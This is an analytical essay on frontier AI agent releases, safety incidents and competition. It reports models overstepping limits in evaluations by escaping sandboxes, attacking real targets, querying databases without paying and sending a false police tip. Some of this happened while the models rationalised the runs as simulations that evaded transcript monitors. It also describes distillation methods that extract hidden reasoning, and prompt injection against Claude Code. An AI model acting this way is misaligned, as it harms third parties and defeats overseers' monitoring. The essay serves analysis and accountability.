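Anthropic emphasised that Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did much better than Mythos 5, but in the hacking exercise they did no better than the older, less capable Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The improvement in the sandbox test is more convincing because it appears across several models. Anthropic called Mythos 5 the model most likely to try to escape, but reported a higher figure for Sonnet 4.6.

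The sandbox results also suggest that the problem extends beyond hacking tests, because several of these models pushed against clear limits during routine programming tasks. Anthropic thinks the behaviour in the four incidents is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to attack anything, and it is probably right about the break-ins themselves.

In every harmful run, the newer models had first written, correctly, that their environment was simulated. This makes the results hard to interpret, because a model that behaves badly only when it recognises a simulation might be harmless outside one, or it might be using the simulation to rationalise harm it was already inclined to do.

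AISI's experiments support the less charitable reading, at least for Mythos 5. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that in August AISI wasn't yet sure when the agent had understood that its actions were real. AISI researchers later gave Mythos 5 a summary of its work so far, then either let it continue or asked whether continuing would be harmful. They repeatedly edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, but the attack rate did not fall. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people.

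The problem was most prominent in Mythos 5, but other companies' models showed similar results. The researchers recommended that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation.

Anthropic and AISI disagree about why newer Claude models did better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) described the dispute as being over whether the models were better trained or more aware that they were being tested. By contrast, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reported that OpenAI's new flagship, with its hacking classifiers switched off, took unauthorised actions more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5.

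### Had two years of released agents prepared the developers?

By the summer of 2026, Anthropic had been selling agents for almost two years, and its products had some of the right protections. Anthropic checked the hacking classifiers on Fable 5 against the three incidents it studied in depth and found that they would have blocked all three. The classifiers flagged more than 40% of the turns in each incident, and one flag is enough to end a session.

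Auto mode's results were more mixed. It would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of those in Opus 4.7's attack, probably enough to stop both. It would have denied only 7% of the internal model's actions, perhaps because they looked like a normal exercise, which the classifier had instructions to allow. Anthropic built auto mode partly because it had learned that users were approving everything, so these results are decent evidence that a lesson from real use could help contain a much stronger model.

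But Anthropic had left these protections off where it was running its strongest models, because a hacking classifier would constantly interrupt a hacking test, and no other monitoring was adequate. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a large security effort that began in April and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. It admits that this effort overlooked evaluations, especially those that outside companies ran.

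A monitor that reads transcripts after the fact would not have caught the worst case either. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When researchers showed it only the actions and their results, it flagged about half. Monitoring customers had taught Anthropic to look for people who hide their intentions, but had not prepared this monitor for an agent that gave innocent explanations for its conduct, whether sincere or not.

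Anthropic had already reported milder recklessness and biased reasoning in its system cards, and users of coding agents had often complained that agents broke explicit instructions. But the company had never run a test in which a hacking exercise had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs about whether it was real. By the four-part test for a useful lesson, the earlier warnings had provided knowledge but hadn't changed the safeguards that mattered here.

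Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5. It trained one on tasks with a legitimate obstacle, rewarding it only for accepting failure instead of trying to get around the obstacle. It trained the other without those tasks and also penalised it for asking unnecessary questions. The second version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but employees found it much more usable. Anthropic chose that version after concluding that customers would probably prefer it too.

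The company had weak evidence at the time that the exercises made the model lazy, and the difference in test scores was within the normal variation between training runs. It now believes that leaving them out was a mistake that probably contributed to Mythos 5's unusual behaviour. Developers can learn from users that people dislike an agent that stops to ask, and if they act on this they may remove a habit that would have prevented an accident.

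### The responses, and smaller incidents since

Anthropic stopped its hacking tests while it worked on containment. It built a classifier that blocks attempts to escape a test, ends the run and alerts a person. It also paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. Outside testers who use its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards must now check that the test is sealed and that the task has a solution. They must also phrase limits as instructions, writing "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access".

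AISI paused its riskiest tests as well and added live monitoring and tighter internet controls. It was able to resume most of its testing by 1 October, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). These changes are sensible, and both organisations learned that they should make them without needing evidence from customers.

*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 9 October, described further cases that Anthropic considered much less severe. After an analysis tool failed, Mythos Preview used a flaw in a university's server to run commands. Mythos 5 queried a state agency's database without paying, using an access token that the agency's website gives every visitor. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reported that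 Anthropic responded by cutting off live internet access in all its internal evaluations.

In one case, Haiku 4.5, a small model assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, sent Philadelphia's police a false tip about an unsolved murder on 18 July. The police system marked the message as spam, Anderson (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*. Anthropic did not discover the tip until 28 September, and the police department called the two-month delay unacceptable.

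These cases resemble ordinary computer use far more than the break-ins do. In another test, in 2026, the small model Haiku 4.5 was told to stop before submitting a form but submitted it several times because it expected one more confirmation page. Operator had skipped a confirmation more than a year earlier, when it bought Fowler's eggs. Developers have known about this kind of mistake since before the first release.

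In September, OpenAI also disclosed six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour by its models. Outside checks on Anthropic remain incomplete. METR's agreement to investigate the four break-ins gave it broad access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks, but METR doesn't appear to have published its findings. Its November report on how Anthropic uses AI in Anthropic's own research is separate from that investigation, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* pointed out.

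In October, METR published a narrower review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). It was based only on Anthropic's internal risk report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. The reviewers' best guess was that, as Anthropic claimed, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. They based this mainly on the models' still-limited abilities, and less on the safeguards or training.

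## Whether the releases sped up competitors

It is harder to tell whether a release sped up competitors than to trace a deleted database to the agent that deleted it, because investigators can't observe when a rival would have launched its own agent if Anthropic or OpenAI had waited. A release can speed rivals up by pressing them to launch, by showing that customers will pay, or by giving them a model to copy. There is little direct evidence that the first computer-use launches put much pressure on rivals. Claude Code's commercial success clearly led OpenAI to shift money and staff. Anthropic has reported that Chinese laboratories copied from Claude on a very large scale, though nobody has published how much time this saved them.

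### Three launches in three months

Anthropic released computer use on 22 October 2024. Claude scored 14.9% on the OSWorld benchmark, almost twice the 7.7% that Anthropic reported for the next-best model of the same kind. On 11 December, Google announced Project Mariner, an agent that worked in the Chrome browser, and let a small group of testers try it. OpenAI launched Operator on 23 January 2025 with an OSWorld score of 38.1%. OpenAI put the previous best at 22.0%, which Claude had reached with more steps per task, so Operator's lead was about 16 points rather than the 23 points found by comparing it with Claude's 14.9%.

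The order of the launches is consistent with Anthropic having started a race, but also with several companies having each spent a year on the same idea. The short gaps between launches suggest independent work. Google announced its agent seven weeks after Anthropic did, and OpenAI followed Anthropic by three months. If OpenAI had started from nothing in October, it would have had to train a model, recruit red-teamers from twenty countries and sign up DoorDash, Uber and the other launch partners in those three months, which is hard to believe.

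OpenAI's own results also show that other developers had built good browser agents before Operator. On WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on simulated websites, Operator's model scored 58.1%, and the best earlier agent built only for web browsing had scored 57.1%. On WebVoyager, which uses live sites such as Amazon and Google Maps, Operator's model and the best earlier browsing agent both scored 87.0%. Anthropic's contribution in October was to start selling a leading model that could operate a whole desktop.

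The best evidence about OpenAI's side comes from reporting by The Information, which Landymore relayed in *There's a Fascinating Reason OpenAI Is Afraid to Launch Its AI-Powered "Agents"* shortly before Operator came out. OpenAI had been among the first companies to work on agents, but it was holding its own back because of prompt injection. Anthropic's "laissez faire" attitude surprised some OpenAI employees. Anthropic had acknowledged the danger but mostly advised developers to keep Claude away from sensitive data.

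If this account is right, OpenAI was already holding back an agent before Anthropic's launch, so it didn't get the idea from Anthropic. The launch could still have led OpenAI to release its agent sooner. OpenAI released Operator before it had solved prompt injection, since almost a quarter of the known attacks in its test still worked. It must therefore have decided that its protections were good enough. A competitor's product already on sale could easily have influenced that decision, but no document or testimony shows that it did.

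The delay was useful in any case. OpenAI's Operator came with a prompt-injection monitor, blocked some sites and required supervision. Anthropic's beta had classifiers and written advice, but left developers to build much of the protection. The difference was partly because Anthropic was selling to developers and OpenAI to consumers.

Anthropic's launch may have made OpenAI more careful. Rehberger soon hijacked Claude in public with a simple web page, which showed other developers what could go wrong. A first release puts pressure on rivals to launch sooner, but it also gives them information about risks that may lead them to delay.

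### Claude Code and the market for coding agents

Coding agents came out in a similar order in 2025. OpenAI released Codex CLI 51 days after Claude Code came out, then the cloud version of Codex in May. Google released Gemini CLI on 25 June.

Copying is more plausible here than with computer use. Training a model to click in the right place is a research project, but a company that already has a good coding model can build a terminal program around it in a few weeks. However, the start-up Cognition had announced a coding agent, Devin, in March 2024, before Anthropic released its own. According to The Information's *OpenAI, in Duel With Anthropic, Doubles Down on AI That Writes Software*, OpenAI was also responding to Anthropic's strength in programming more generally, by developing some tools that would work inside existing code editors and others that would take on bigger software projects.

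The evidence is much better for 2026, because OpenAI's executives told their staff why they were changing course. At a company-wide meeting, Fidji Simo, who ran the company's applications business, called Anthropic's gains a "wake-up call", according to Quartz's *OpenAI's top executives are shifting focus toward coding and enterprise*, which relayed a Wall Street Journal account. Simo told employees that OpenAI was acting as though it faced a "code red" and must not be distracted by "side quests". The account attributed Anthropic's lead among businesses and developers largely to Claude Code and Cowork. Tech Brew's *OpenAI's new main quest is an old one* (2026) dates the report to the week of 18 March.

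OpenAI then shifted money and people to Codex. Altman, Simo and the finance chief, Sarah Friar, reviewed the company's projects and decided to invest in Codex, according to DT Next's *High-wire act*. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, later wrote in a memo that the company was merging its product efforts to focus on "the agentic future", and EMARKETER's *OpenAI consolidates product teams around all-in-one AI experiences* described Codex as increasingly central to that plan. By August, OpenAI had begun winding down its video app Sora, a partnership with Disney, and the Atlas browser. eWeek's *OpenAI's Reset* reported that the company had moved resources to Codex and combined the Codex and ChatGPT product and computing teams.

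OpenAI had a strong reason to do this. Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion, against about $40 billion for OpenAI, according to TIME figures repeated by eWeek. The pressure also showed at the press briefing for the Codex Mac app. Altman joined the call, though he rarely joins OpenAI's briefings any more, according to Sources' *OpenAI takes aim at Anthropic's coding mojo*. A reporter on the call said Claude Code was having its "ChatGPT moment".

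This is the clearest case of one company's agent speeding up a rival's, because OpenAI's own leaders named Claude Code as the cause. The size of the effect is still uncertain. OpenAI took resources from other projects, so Claude Code may not have raised its total spending on AI. One of those projects, Atlas, was itself an agent, and Claude Code's success may have helped to end it as a separate product. Altman also told TIME that OpenAI had fallen behind in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, so the company was correcting its pretraining as well as its choice of products.

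Work on coding agents also affects the pace of AI more than work on video does, because AI companies use coding agents to build their next models. Shifting work from video to coding agents could therefore speed up the field even if total spending stayed the same.

Customer spending sped up competitors, and Anthropic earned most of that money from Claude Code, which it had never defended as a way to learn about risk. The releases that came with a safety argument gave much weaker evidence of demand. The fall in ChatGPT agent's audience suggests that OpenAI's browsing agents had trouble keeping users. If Anthropic had withheld computer use in 2024 but still sold Claude Code in 2025, OpenAI would probably have faced nearly the same pressure in 2026.

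### OpenClaw and the pressure on Anthropic

In early 2026, Anthropic was reacting to another developer's release. OpenClaw is an agent platform that people run on their own computers, using whichever AI model they choose. It became so popular that it set off another race, according to *Anthropic eyes its own version of OpenClaw* (Jones, 2026). Nvidia hurried to announce a version called NemoClaw, which it marketed as more secure. Anthropic then "rushed" out Dispatch, a feature of Cowork that lets people send Claude instructions by phone while it works on their desktop. Jones also reports that OpenAI acquired OpenClaw.

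Anthropic launched Dispatch around 17 March 2026. After the desktop release on 23 March, people could use Dispatch to have Claude operate their Macs. Anthropic presented the desktop release as a way to learn from use and didn't mention OpenClaw. A journalist interpreted the timing as "rushed", which is believable because Dispatch closely resembled what OpenClaw's users already had.

OpenClaw also showed how badly an agent can go wrong when nobody is responsible for its security. According to the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, the security company SecurityScorecard found more than 135,000 exposed installations leaking access keys within weeks of OpenClaw's wide adoption. Koi Security found that 12% of the add-ons in OpenClaw's marketplace were malicious. An agent from Anthropic that scans for prompt injections and asks before it opens a new application is a real improvement on that.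 Anthropic's hurry may have made people safer if they switched from OpenClaw to Dispatch, but Dispatch exposed more users to risk if it mostly attracted people who would never have installed OpenClaw. Neither company has published figures that would show which happened.

The episode gives some support to the view that agents were coming anyway, because a project outside the big laboratories had built one that people wanted. But OpenClaw relied on models that others had trained and then sold or published. It needed a model that could choose actions and use tools well, and the leading companies had spent the previous year improving those skills. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore helped make OpenClaw possible, and it later put pressure on Anthropic.

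### Copying by distillation

A competitor can also record an agent at work and train its own model on the recordings. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation. Companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, but distilling Anthropic's or OpenAI's models without permission breaks their terms of service.

Copying an agent's skills this way is fairly simple:

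1. The copier gives the model a task, such as fixing a bug, along with a list of tools.
2. It records the model's reasoning, every action the model requests, and every result.
3. It throws out bad records, often by asking an AI model to grade them.
4. It trains its own model to produce the same next step at each point in the good records.

The reasoning is valuable because a new model trained on it learns how to approach a problem as well as what to answer. Anthropic normally shows customers only a summary of Claude's reasoning. According to Anthropic, Alibaba got around this by adding the same instruction to every request, which made Claude write out its reasoning in the reply. Moonshot and DeepSeek took the coded reference that Claude returns in place of its full reasoning and got Claude to turn it back into text in a new session.

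Anthropic first described such campaigns at length on 23 February 2026, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, and described many more in its September report. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the laboratories bought access through resellers who ran thousands of fake accounts. The table lists the campaigns for which Anthropic published a count. An exchange is one request and one reply.

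| Company | Period | Exchanges | What the company sought, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Disclosed February 2026 | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, replies that would pass Chinese censorship |
| Moonshot | Disclosed February 2026 | Over 3.4 million | Agentic reasoning, tool use, coding, data analysis, computer-use agents, vision |
| MiniMax | Disclosed February 2026 | Over 13 million | Agentic coding, tool use |
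| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April 2026 | Over 400,000 | Improved versions of its own users' conversations and coding sessions |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million | Reasoning, agentic tasks, software engineering, long tasks |
| Moonshot | May to July 2026 | Over 23 million | Reasoning |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July 2026 | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, and later hacking skills |
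| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | Over 12.1 million | Reasoning, partly from coding-agent sessions |

Agent skills were a main target of the copying, but their share of it is hard to determine. In the February figures, MiniMax made about 79% of the exchanges, and both of the targets Anthropic listed for it were agent skills. Moonshot made most of the rest. Its list mixed agent skills with others and was the only one of the three to mention computer use. For Alibaba, Anthropic named agentic tasks and software engineering among the targets but gave no breakdown, so the 151 million exchanges can't all be counted as copying an agent.

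The totals also need care because an agent makes a new request at every step, so one task can produce dozens of exchanges. If the average task took 50, then 151 million exchanges would be about three million tasks. In a letter to two US senators dated 10 June, Anthropic had also accused Alibaba, counting 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*. That period overlaps with the later one, so the two figures can't be added.

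The copying continued after Anthropic exposed it in February. DeepSeek's known exchanges rose from about 150,000 to 12 million in two weeks, although better detection could explain part of the increase. When Anthropic banned one pool of Alibaba's accounts, the traffic quickly moved to another. MiniMax had redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

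#### Whether the copiers needed an agent product

A laboratory that wants to distil an agent needs only ordinary paid access to the model. It can write the loop and the tools itself, so it doesn't need Claude Code or any other finished agent. Other companies' models have been targeted too. According to Lawfare, Google reported an attack that used 100,000 queries to Gemini. OpenAI was already accusing DeepSeek of using its models' outputs in January 2025, the month OpenAI released its first agent. DeepSeek must have gathered any such data earlier, from chatbots and general models.

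Agent products made the copying easier in one respect, because they produced long records of real work. DeepSeek picked out customers who were using its models through coding tools such as Claude Code, and passed some of their requests to Claude while the customers thought they were getting DeepSeek's answers. Xiaomi recorded its own users' coding sessions and replayed them through Claude. Anthropic found that the diverted requests exposed private information, including live passwords for a Russian government database.

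Withholding only the product would therefore have done little to prevent this kind of copying, since the skill is in the model. Anthropic could have prevented it by not training Claude to use computers and write code so well, or by not selling the models that had those skills. It has some evidence that the second option works. By September 2026, it had seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it supplied only by invitation.

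The laboratories also used Claude in their own research. Alibaba used it to help build training environments and study new model designs, and SenseTime used it to write its distillation software and to start and monitor training runs. This kind of help would speed up a rival even if distillation failed.

#### How much time it saved

On 8 September 2026, three US agencies (the NSA, CISA and the FBI) accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models since at least late 2024. CyberScoop reported that the agencies called this the core of the companies' development strategy. In their advisory, the agencies also said that companies that do this have "significantly shorter AI development timelines", according to The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are 'groundless'*, but they didn't say how much shorter.

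The government's case has gaps. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) noted that the agencies offered no direct evidence that the Chinese government directed the campaigns. The agencies' list of DeepSeek's targets also includes models such as Claude 3.7 and GPT-5, which came out after DeepSeek released R1, the model that made it famous, in January 2025. Those models could have helped only DeepSeek's later versions. The advisory is more specific about agents. For example, it accuses MiniMax of targeting Claude Code and using prompt injection to try to convince the agent that it was a MiniMax product.

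Anthropic said its own research showed that distillation can greatly improve a model's agent and coding skills with fewer exchanges than these companies took, but it published no scores. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued that abilities gained this way may not hold up over time, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Both could be right, since a company that copies a model may catch up to it quickly and then struggle to go further by itself.

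Anthropic also has reasons to emphasise the damage. It supports limits on selling advanced chips to China, and in its February post it cited the campaigns as an argument for them. Its evidence that the traffic took place looks solid, because it could match accounts to particular laboratories and sometimes to particular researchers. It has much weaker evidence of how much Claude contributed to the finished Chinese models.

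#### What the accused companies and China replied

The companies have said little in response. Alibaba didn't immediately respond to the June accusation, according to Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*. Moonshot declined to comment on the September advisory.

China's commerce ministry replied for the companies, calling the American claims groundless and describing distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones. It threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese firms (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, in the state-run Global Times). In the same newspaper, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quoted Tian Feng, who used to head a research institute at SenseTime.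 Tian accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder" behind it, three months before Anthropic named SenseTime among the companies that had distilled Claude.

The ministry is right that distillation is common, but that doesn't answer Anthropic's complaint, which is about fake accounts, stolen payment cards and stolen access keys. No company in the industry defends those as normal practice. The charge of double standards is harder to dismiss. Music publishers are suing Anthropic for training Claude on song lyrics without a licence, which Anthropic defends as fair use. Lichtenberg (2026), writing in Fortune, described the February accusations as part of a long debate over what counts as fraud and what is standard practice.

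The worst consequence of distillation for the early-release argument is that it copies an agent's skills without its safeguards. Anthropic trained Claude to resist prompt injections and added classifiers, but a laboratory that copies Claude's behaviour on coding tasks doesn't get the classifiers and probably doesn't get most of the caution. It can then publish the resulting model for anyone to download. Whatever Anthropic learned from real use protects people who use Claude, but some of Claude's abilities also spread to people who use the copied model instead.

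### The argument over Anthropic and acceleration

Anthropic had earlier expressed more reluctance to speed up AI progress. In a 2023 statement of its views on safety, it wrote that this was why it generally didn't publish research on making models more capable. It had finished training the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, but used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began to deploy Claude only once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

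The release of computer use was a clear departure from that caution, because Claude was well ahead of other models at it and Anthropic advertised being first. The 2023 statement wasn't a promise never to lead, and the company had left itself room to change its mind. But people who had supported Anthropic because they expected it to follow had reason to feel misled.

Remmelt Ellen, an organiser of the AI Safety Camp research programme, argued in a 2025 essay that Anthropic's leading researchers had acted as moderate accelerationists. In Ellen's account, they helped scale up language models at OpenAI and then founded a competing company, while the AI safety community gave them money, staff and goodwill. Mikhail Samin, who runs an AI safety non-profit, argued the same year that Anthropic's leaders had given people the impression that the company wouldn't advance the frontier of AI, and then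 advanced it. Samin thought the company's governance was too weak to hold its leaders to what they had said.

Both critics were writing about Anthropic's whole history, of which agents are only a part. The record on agents fits their view that Anthropic became a leader whose success rivals felt they had to match, as OpenAI's "code red" shows. It fits less well with any claim that Anthropic started the race to build computer-use agents, because OpenAI was already working on them.

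Anthropic's defenders have two replies. The first is that agents were inevitable, as the company wrote when it launched its Chrome pilot. This is probably true, but critics who worry about acceleration accept that somebody would have built agents eventually. They object to having them sooner, which could happen even if agents were inevitable.

The argument that competitors would have released agents anyway is more useful when it includes a date. If OpenAI was going to release Operator in early 2025 whatever Anthropic did, Anthropic's October 2024 launch brought the first such product forward by about three months and may have changed nothing else. The evidence on computer use is compatible with this. The same case is harder to make for Claude Code, because OpenAI spent much of 2025 on video, shopping and a browser, and prioritized coding only after Anthropic had shown how much money coding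 products could make.

The second reply is that the field is safer with a careful company leading it. A leader can show that safeguards don't ruin a product, give its safety researchers the strongest models to study, and set a standard that customers and governments expect every company to meet. Some acceleration may be worth accepting if this works, which depends on rivals copying the safeguards as well as the products.

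### Whether rivals copied the safeguards

The best precedent for one developer influencing its competitors predates the agents. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind released comparable frameworks in December 2023 and May 2024, respectively. Anthropic's example probably encouraged the others, though the policies differ a good deal and governments were also asking for them.

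There are fewer examples among agents, and the first is a counterexample, since OpenAI's Operator launched with more built-in protection than Anthropic's beta, released three months earlier. Anthropic's browser extension, released in August 2025, asked users to confirm purchases and other risky steps, much as Operator already did. Anthropic may have borrowed this from OpenAI, or both companies may have reached an obvious idea separately.

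Both companies introduced automatic reviewers in 2026 to deal with approval fatigue, and they may also have developed these independently, since each had studied the problem among its own employees. Nvidia's NemoClaw is a better example of competition improving safety, because Nvidia marketed its version as more secure than the original, and suppliers readily copy a safeguard when customers can see that they need it.

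Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have also agreed to share information about attempts to copy their models through distillation, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Music Business Worldwide. They had a strong reason to agree, because sharing this information protects their own investments.

Anthropic has put a lot of work into defending against prompt injection, and its rivals had not caught up by the autumn of 2026. In the September version of Gray Swan's benchmark, most models from other companies were at least twenty times as easy to hijack as Anthropic's best. That result gives little support to the idea that one company's example raises standards at the others. Shared benchmarks may change this, because customers can now see the difference before choosing a supplier.

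A careful leading developer also can't protect the field while less protected models with similar abilities, including its own, are on sale. Zhipu tried to distil hacking skills from Claude Fable but gave up when it found that Anthropic's safeguards spoiled the results. It then switched to the older Opus 4.6 and to another American company's leading model, because its staff judged that their safeguards were weaker.

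### What would settle the size of the effect

OpenAI's and Google's launch plans from before Anthropic's release on 22 October 2024 would largely show whether it pressured them to launch sooner. If OpenAI had already scheduled Operator for January, Anthropic's release didn't bring it forward. If OpenAI had planned to launch in the summer, researchers could check when the date changed, who changed it and what safety work the company dropped or postponed. Notes from the meetings where OpenAI judged its prompt injection defences good enough would be especially useful.

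To tell whether Claude Code drew new money into AI or mainly moved it from one project to another, researchers would need monthly figures for the staff and computing power each company devoted to coding agents, along with its total spending. OpenAI's public statements establish that a shift took place, but not which of these happened.

A laboratory could measure the effect of distillation by training two copies of a model in the same way, except that only one is also trained on Claude's records. It would test both on OSWorld and on coding tasks, then measure how much longer the other copy took to catch up by ordinary means. If the copy trained on the records reached a given score in June and the other reached it in September, distillation saved three months. Alibaba has the data to do this for its Qwen models but has no reason to publish the result. Anthropic has done related research and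 could release its results, though that could teach others which methods work best.

Outsiders could make a rougher comparison using Mythos. Anthropic released some models to the public and restricted others to invited customers, so researchers could compare how long rivals took to match each kind. The restricted models were the strongest and would be harder to match anyway, so a longer delay wouldn't prove that restricting access had slowed rivals down. But if rivals matched them just as quickly, that would be good evidence that public access speeds rivals up less than critics fear.

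## What the developers did once the models were no longer weak

In October 2024, Anthropic argued that it was better to introduce computer use while its models needed only ASL-2 protections. Seven months later, it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections, and it kept releasing agents that ran on its stronger models. The original argument depended on the models being weak, so developers needed a different reason to release the later agents unless they had learned enough from the early ones to make the stronger ones safe.

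### Safeguards against biological weapons

Anthropic turned on ASL-3 protections for Opus 4 in May 2025, when it could no longer rule out that the model needed them but had not established that it did. Acting early gave the company time to test and refine the protections "before we needed them". The same argument is made for releasing agents early, but it is stronger for safeguards, because adding a protection too soon does much less harm than adding it too late.

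The worrying results were about biology. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that in internal tests the model was better than earlier models at advising novices on making biological weapons, according to Garrison Lovely's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* in Obsolete.

Anthropic's main protection was classifiers that read both the user's messages and the model's replies, and block a narrow class of dangerous information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic trained them on invented examples, both harmful and harmless. When somebody finds a way past them, the company can generate many similar attacks and train a new classifier on those. Anthropic also began limiting how fast data can leave its systems. A large model's files are so big that a thief would need a long time to copy them out, and the unusual traffic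 could reveal the theft.

Anthropic didn't mention agents when it explained this decision, and it had planned the protections before it had any computer-use customers. Its policy history (Anthropic, 2026) contains a plan dated 15 October 2024, a week before computer use came out. The plan already included the real-time classifiers, a slower layer of monitoring, and a procedure for responding to new attacks. Experience with computer use may have improved the slower layer, since by February 2025 Anthropic was extending its computer-use monitoring system to cover the same kinds of weapons. But capability tests are enough to explain the decision.

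The low-stakes argument also implied that Anthropic would fix its agents' main weaknesses before its models needed ASL-3 protections, but it did not. Prompt injection was still unsolved when Anthropic opened the Chrome pilot, three months after adopting those protections.

OpenAI reached a similar point in July 2025, when it rated ChatGPT agent "High" in biology and chemistry as a precaution. The corresponding safeguards included training the model to refuse dangerous requests and monitoring it continuously. Six months earlier, OpenAI had required Operator to score "medium" or below, but it now relied on safeguards to make a potentially much more dangerous agent acceptable. OpenAI has not linked this decision to anything it saw Operator's customers do, and records of everyday tasks such as ordering groceries would have been of little use in assessing biological risks.

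### A policy that kept changing

In Lovely's view, Anthropic broke a promise by releasing Opus 4. The company had committed in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. The version in force in May 2025 didn't define ASL-4 in the detail originally promised.

An Anthropic spokesperson told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was "outdated". An October 2024 revision, the spokesperson said, had redefined the levels as increasingly strict sets of protections, and the company no longer had to define the next level in advance. After the article came out, Anthropic added that its current policy did include capability thresholds for ASL-4. Lovely replied that Anthropic had also promised "warning sign evaluations" in the original policy, meaning tests to show when a model was getting close to the threshold.

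The spokesperson also denied that Anthropic could change its commitments whenever it liked. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have to propose a change, and the board has to approve it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic set up to hold itself accountable. Lovely replied that Anthropic designed this process, judges its own compliance, and faces no penalty for breaking the policy except damage to its reputation.

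Anthropic published the change in a marked-up copy of the policy. The old promise mattered for early release because it required Anthropic to define the next level of danger before reaching the current one, and so to commit in advance to a point after which a release would no longer count as early. Since October 2024, Anthropic has been able to decide that point as it goes along, and it has revised the policy often.

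| Date | Version | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 15 October 2024 | 2.0 | Levels become sets of protections that a model's capabilities trigger |
| 31 March 2025 | 2.1 | New threshold for helping state weapons programmes; threshold for automated AI research split in two |
| 14 May 2025 | 2.2 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders |
| 24 February 2026 | 3.0 | Complete rewrite, with published safety roadmaps and regular Risk Reports |
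| 2 April 2026 | 3.1 | Clearer threshold for AI speeding up AI research; states that Anthropic remains free to pause |
| 29 April 2026 | 3.2 | The Trust can request outside review of Risk Reports and must approve the reviewers |
| 26 May 2026 | 3.3 | Revised threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |

The May 2025 change narrowed the ASL-3 security standard days before Anthropic first had to meet it. Some later changes strengthened the policy, such as the one that gave the Trust more power.

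On 10 February 2026, Anthropic reported trouble with its own tests. It wrote that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research, but that ruling out a crossing was getting harder and required judgments "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its policy replaced most of the fixed requirements with a duty to make a strong argument that the risks were under control.

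Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, complained that the new version of the policy abandoned Anthropic's commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't show that the risk was acceptable. Anthropic reasoned that if one careful developer paused while less careful ones carried on, the world could be less safe. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. The policy still allows Anthropic to pause, but permission is much weaker than an obligation, especially for a company with close competitors.

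### Withholding Mythos and releasing Fable

Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026. In April it announced Mythos Preview but did not put it on general sale, which would have let any paying customer use it to find unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser. Instead, it gave the model to selected security companies and other partners, in a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair important software first. Mowshowitz described Mythos Preview in *Claude Mythos* as the first model since GPT-2 that its developer had initially kept from the public entirely.

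Amodei later wrote that releasing the model to everyone would have made more economic sense, and that Anthropic had probably sacrificed much of a lead of several months. Amodei has an obvious interest in saying so, but four months is a significant delay in this industry. The delay also gave defenders the head start that *The Oracle's Gambit* had found valuable.

Anthropic's experience with earlier agents may have influenced its decision to delay Mythos. By then it knew that attackers could get past Claude's refusals by posing as security testers, and that it might take weeks to find and ban them. Those weaknesses would have been much more dangerous in a model with Mythos's hacking skills. But the skills alone were enough to explain the delay, and Anthropic could measure them before any customers used the model.

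On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released the next model in two forms, which share the same underlying weights (the numbers a model learns in training). Fable 5 went on general sale. Mythos 5, without the safeguards for hacking and biology, went only to vetted partners. Fable's new classifiers look for four things:

- hacking
- biology and chemistry
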